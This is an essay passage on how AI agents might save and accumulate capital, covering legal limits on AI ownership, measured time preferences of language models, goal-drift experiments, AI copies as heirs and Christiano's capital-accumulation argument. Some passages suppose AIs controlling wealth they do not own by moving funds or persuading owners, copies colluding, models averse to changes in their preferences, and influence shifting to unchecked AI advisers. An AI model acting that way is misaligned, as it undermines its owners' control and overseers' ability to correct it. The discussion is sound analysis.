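The savers in the models above are people, families and foundations, but an AI agent could also save and invest. Economic theory predicts how each condition would affect any saver with given goals. Researchers have measured a few relevant traits of AI models, mostly in short simulated tasks. How AI agents would manage real fortunes over decades is still conjecture.

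### Whose wealth it is

When an AI adviser invests for a human owner, the AI owns nothing and the owner decides how much to spend. The amount saved therefore depends on the owner's patience, not the AI's. Trammell and Patel have this case in mind when they predict that the wealth gap between the highest savers and everyone else will widen.

The adviser still has to learn how patient its owner is. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gave each participant two AI agents. One saw the person's past choices, and the other read instructions the person had written. The agent that saw past choices did better, largely because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. If an owner can't describe their own patience, the AI may act on its own assumption about it.

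An AI with a fixed mandate manages a fund under instructions that nobody revises, such as "reinvest everything for a century." The mandate determines how patient the AI is. Human trustees can already run such a fund, within the legal limits on trusts, and let AI choose the investments.

Two governments have considered letting AI run companies with few humans involved. Delaware's proposed "AIC" would let an AI agent sign contracts, own property and be sued within a supervised trial (Stan 2026, *Delaware AIC*). The plan still seems to require one human, judging by *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley 2026). Delaware was still considering it in mid-November (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). In Argentina, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a draft law in May for companies operated by AI (PYMNTS 2026, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires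 No Human Boss*).

An AI might also hold wealth for goals of its own, but American law is moving against this. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood or consciousness, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts such bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which considers these laws premature. An Ohio bill would explicitly bar AI systems from owning property or leading a business (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that AI personhood would be disastrous, and recommend that natural persons keep control.

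These laws currently limit an AI with its own goals more tightly than any of the economic conditions do. But an AI that can move the money in an account, or persuade the account's owner, could control wealth it doesn't legally own.

### Borrowing and shared risk

If an AI can't be party to a contract, no lender can enforce a loan to it, so its borrowing limit is zero, as in Becker's economy.

If the law changed, an AI could probably pledge more of its future income than a person can, because a lender could take over its software and the computers it runs on, while workers can't sell themselves. The lender would only have to leave enough to keep the AI running, since otherwise the income would stop. Suppose an AI earns $100 a year and costs $60 a year to run. At an interest rate of 6.38%, it could pledge the other $40 a year as interest on a debt of $627. It would then keep only enough to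 cover its running costs, which is Ramsey's subsistence limit with computing in place of food.

Competition could remove even the $40. If anyone can run another copy of the same model, the copies will undercut each other until they earn only their running costs. An AI without capital would then have no spare income to pledge to lenders, so a borrowing limit would have nothing to protect.

Uninsured risk gives impatient savers a reason to hold some capital, but copies of an AI could insure each other. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance every year of losing its income, which means a standard deviation of about 10% of that income. If n copies share all losses equally, and c is the correlation between any two copies' losses, the standard deviation falls to

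$$10\%\times\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{n}}$$

With 100 copies and no correlation, this is 1%, and there is almost no reason to hold a buffer. With a correlation of 0.25, it stays at about 5% no matter how many copies join.

AI agents' earnings could plausibly be highly correlated. Many AI entities run on the same model, so a single defect can cause harm through all of them at once, according to the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Zucca is concerned with who pays for the harm, but the same defect could also stop all the copies from earning.

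A shared failure gives an AI a reason to save only if the AI survives to use its savings. Savings help if a defect stops it from earning for a year, but they are useless to it if its developer withdraws the model for good, so the risk of permanent withdrawal acts like a risk of death.

### How patient language models are

Researchers measure the patience of language models, the systems behind chatbots, by asking them to choose between money now and more money later. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated yearly discount rates of roughly 170% to 220% for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The rates were higher when the questions were in languages whose grammar marks the future strongly.

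In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. The usual scoring assumes that a reward d days away keeps a fraction 1/(1 + kd) of its value, so a lower k means more patience. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, and the models' k was three to eight times lower.

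*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It raised the larger sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times, and swapped the order of the options half the time. The interest rate that best fitted a model's choices ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

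The next table converts all three sets of results into the same terms.

| Who is choosing | What $100 in six months is worth today |
|---|---|
| People, on the questionnaire | $30 |
| Models, on the questionnaire | $56 to $77 |
| GPT-3.5 | $56 to $61 |
| 16 models choosing for a user | $94 to $98 |

The experiments tested different models, but the wide range probably also reflects differences between the questions. People, for example, discount small sums more steeply than large ones.

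None of these experiments measures the kind of patience the Ramsey argument relies on. Anyone who can borrow and lend at 5% should accept a later payment that offers more than 5%, however impatient they are. The rates in *EconEvals* look like ordinary returns on savings and shares, so the models may have estimated what the user could earn elsewhere. If 3.8% and 11.4% were true discount rates, then with logarithmic utility the more patient model's wealth would double relative to the other's every nine years.

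The answers are also sometimes inconsistent. *LLM economicus?* (2024) described models' time discounting as mostly irrational, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices didn't fit any normal pattern of discounting. In *EconEvals*, newer models were more consistent, and changing the user's name had almost no effect.

In a harder test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller payment could meet. The small open model they studied most closely chose the later payment about half the time, depending on the order of the options, even though it would miss the deadline. Leading commercial models such as GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

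An AI's patience is also easy to change from outside. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that reasoning models chose later rewards when a prompt told them to focus on the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues directly altered a small model's internal activity and raised its odds of favouring long-term answers to about 3.4 times the original. If a prompt can change an AI's patience, whoever writes the prompt decides how patient it is.

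A model's answers also may not predict its behavior. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, with the choices they made in dilemmas involving those values. For one large model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when it could answer "it depends" in the ranking questions. When models could also give that answer in the dilemmas, the correlation often fell to zero or below. These experiments didn't cover patience, but they show how much the apparent link between answers and choices depends on the method.

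*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring actual behavior by making 20 models perform the tasks they chose. The more capable models had more consistent preferences. But the models chose between kinds of work, and none had wealth to spend or save. No one has yet measured how an AI would divide its own money between this year and the next.

In theory, an AI's goals matter more than its answers to such questions. An AI that wants a fixed amount of something stops saving once it can afford that amount, like Ramsey's families at bliss. An AI that wants as much of something as possible, and doesn't care when, has a discount rate of zero and would postpone spending for as long as capital earned a return. Impatience that rises with wealth could therefore restrain AIs with limited goals, but nobody knows which kind of goals future systems will have.

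### Replacement and drift as a death rate

Software doesn't age, but developers replace and retrain their models. These changes hardly matter when an AI acts as an adviser, since the owner keeps the wealth and switches to the next model. A fixed mandate can also continue through these changes if each new model follows the same instructions.

For an AI with its own goals, being replaced by a successor with different goals is like dying without an heir. Suppose its discount rate is 1% and it expects a 20% chance of replacement each year. It will then discount next year as heavily as an agent with a 26% discount rate and no risk of replacement, so it should spend its wealth quickly.

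If an AI agent could pass its wealth to a successor that shared its goals, it would have a reason to save and to influence the successor's goals. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to compare possible futures, including some in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to futures that reversed their strongest preferences. The paper adds that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

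An agent's goals can also drift while its model stays the same. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent tested tended to drift further from its instructions in long tasks that put pressure on the goal.

Newer models keep to their goals better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise a simulated hedge fund's profits for 30 quarters, while messages and news pushed them to cut emissions instead. Apart from minor fluctuations, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal. Each model's ten runs covered 75 simulated years in total. By a standard statistical rule, 75 years without a failure are compatible with a drift rate of up to 4% a year, twice the death rate in the earlier examples.

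Suppose a fund spends 1% of its wealth a year and has a 4% yearly chance of drifting, meaning that it abandons its purpose for good. On average, the wealth that still serves the purpose grows only as fast as it would if the fund spent 5% a year and never drifted.

Drift can also pass from one model to the next. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to maximising profit within ten quarters. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini first had to pursue low emissions for 32 quarters as a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. The others often invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings. This is a concern for any century-long mandate because each new model would start from the records of the models before it.

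### Copies as heirs

An AI could divide its fortune among copies of itself, much as a parent divides an estate among many heirs. If all the copies share one goal, the division doesn't dilute the fortune, because all of it still serves that goal.

Suppose an AI gives half its fortune to a new copy of itself, and the original and every copy then do the same in each of nine more rounds. There are now 1,024 AIs. The table shows how much of the fortune still serves the original goal if some new copies permanently adopt other goals.

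| Chance that a new copy's goal diverges | Share of the fortune that still serves the original goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

Copies of a model start with the same dispositions, so they may be unlikely to diverge. Even models from different developers are quite alike. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for question types, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for types of work.

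Identical copies can still come to behave differently if they have different experiences. In the hedge fund simulation, the same model pursued profit when it started afresh but often didn't when it inherited another model's record. Copies can also become rivals without any change in their goals if each wants wealth for itself. They then compete for the same money, and each division of the fortune leaves them with smaller shares, as it does among human heirs.

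### The number of owners and the spread of skill

Large savers limit their saving to keep returns up only when there are very few of them. In the two-household example, three separate patient owners were enough to leave the impatient ones with no capital.

AI advisers don't change the number of owners, but AIs with their own goals are harder to count. Copies that share a goal and act together are a single owner, however many accounts they hold. If a few models came to own most capital this way, each could be large enough to limit its saving to keep returns from falling. Copies that advise different clients might also all save less, if each reasons that the others will decide as it does. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it, since *EconEvals* already includes a small experiment on whether models collude over prices. Either kind of restraint would weaken if automation kept returns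 from falling as capital grew.

Shared models would also make the last two premises of the Ramsey argument more realistic. If all owners use the same model, they have the same forecasts and no reason to bet against each other. They would tend to hold similar, well-diversified portfolios, so luck would hardly affect their relative wealth. Small differences in patience would then show up in their wealth within years instead of centuries. A mistake that everyone shares wouldn't protect the less patient, because no better-informed investor would profit from it.

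AI agents might still differ in their attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that all the models they tested were risk-averse, but to very different degrees. In Yan's model of a growing economy, such differences also affect which agents survive. At 2% growth, risk aversion (γ) would have to differ by about 0.5 to cancel the advantage of a β of 0.96 over 0.95. At 20% growth, a difference of about 0.05 would be enough. So in a fast-growing economy, a small difference in how developers train their models could matter more than patience.

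### Christiano's argument

The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied reasoning much like Ramsey's to AI in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014). The paper treats values, rather than people, as the owners of resources. A value's share is the fraction of resources that people or machines use to promote it. Agents whose values mostly concern the future reinvest nearly everything, while values that call for spending now lose share. Eventually the great majority of resources go to promoting very patient values, and the shares stop changing.

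Christiano calls this model naive and empirically untenable, because patient values plainly don't dominate the world today. He gives four reasons, all of which come from the fact that people are the most important resource and nobody can own the next generation:

1. Children only partly share their parents' values, and people's own values shift during their lives.
2. Most income goes to labour, so someone with 1% of all capital receives only about 0.3% of output.
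3. Governments tax large fortunes and redistribute the money.
4. Owners die, and the managers who succeed them have slightly different values.

The second reason is easy to quantify. If society saves 10% of its income, someone who owns 1% of the capital has to save a third of their own income to keep that share. If capital earned all income, they would only have to save 10%.

Christiano argues that machine intelligence could reverse all four conditions. Owners could choose exactly which values new machines have. Someone with 1% of all resources would own about 1% of the machines, and so receive 1% of what used to be labour income. If machines gained political representation, their values would be represented too, so there would be no particular reason to expect redistribution away from those values. A machine manager, or copies of it, could serve the same values indefinitely.

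He also considers the objection that nobody captures all the value they create. If the lost value disappears, the economy grows more slowly but shares stay the same. If it goes to bystanders, those bystanders are also machines in an automated economy, and an owner can buy a proportional share of them.

He concludes that the arrival of machine intelligence could fix the distribution of influence for a very long time, which he considers "plausible though very far from certain". The argument is theoretical, and the evidence since then supports only parts of it. The first and fourth reversals require machines that keep their values and pass them on. Menon and colleagues found that the best recent models keep a goal under pressure, but that many lose it when they take over from a model that has drifted from it. The third reversal depends on political rights for machines, which several American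 states have voted to deny. The second requires neither of these conditions, since it follows from full automation under existing property law.

Christiano's model also leaves out some of the other conditions: falling returns that would make large owners hold back, owners who become less patient as they grow richer, and lasting differences in investment skill.

### Whether AIs need patience to gain capital

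According to a rival argument, AIs end up with most capital because they are more skilled than people, however impatient they are. When technology changes quickly, the largest gains go to whoever first understands what has become valuable. If AIs have better information than people and act on it faster, they earn higher returns. With logarithmic utility, if an AI earns 15% a year while people earn 10%, its discount rate can be five percentage points higher than theirs and its wealth will still grow as fast.

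Speed also magnifies small differences in accuracy. If the traders in the earlier coin example bet every hour, the patient one would lose its advantage by putting the chance of heads at just 50.08%.

The theory behind this argument is sound, but its conclusion needs further assumptions, including that AIs keep what they earn. If AIs work as advisers, their better information makes their owners richer, but the AIs could still accumulate wealth through fees. An AI that charged 1% of its client's assets each year, and invested all its fees at the same return as the client, would own half of their combined wealth after about 69 years. But if several developers offered equally good advice, or anyone could copy the adviser, competition would push the fee down to the cost of running the adviser.

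The advantage in returns must also be large or long-lasting, because AIs start with almost no wealth. If AIs owned 0.1% of all capital and their wealth grew five percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would need about 138 years to own half, or about 14 years with an advantage of 50 points. If people could hire equally capable advisers within a few years, the gap in returns would close long before AIs owned half, and who gained would again depend on patience.

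Christiano has a related worry that influence may shift to machines with alien values during the transition, before the distribution of influence becomes fixed. That could happen even if the machines had no market advantage, if people gradually stopped checking what their AI advisers did with the money. The owners would still hold legal title, but the AI's own patience would determine how much it spent and reinvested.
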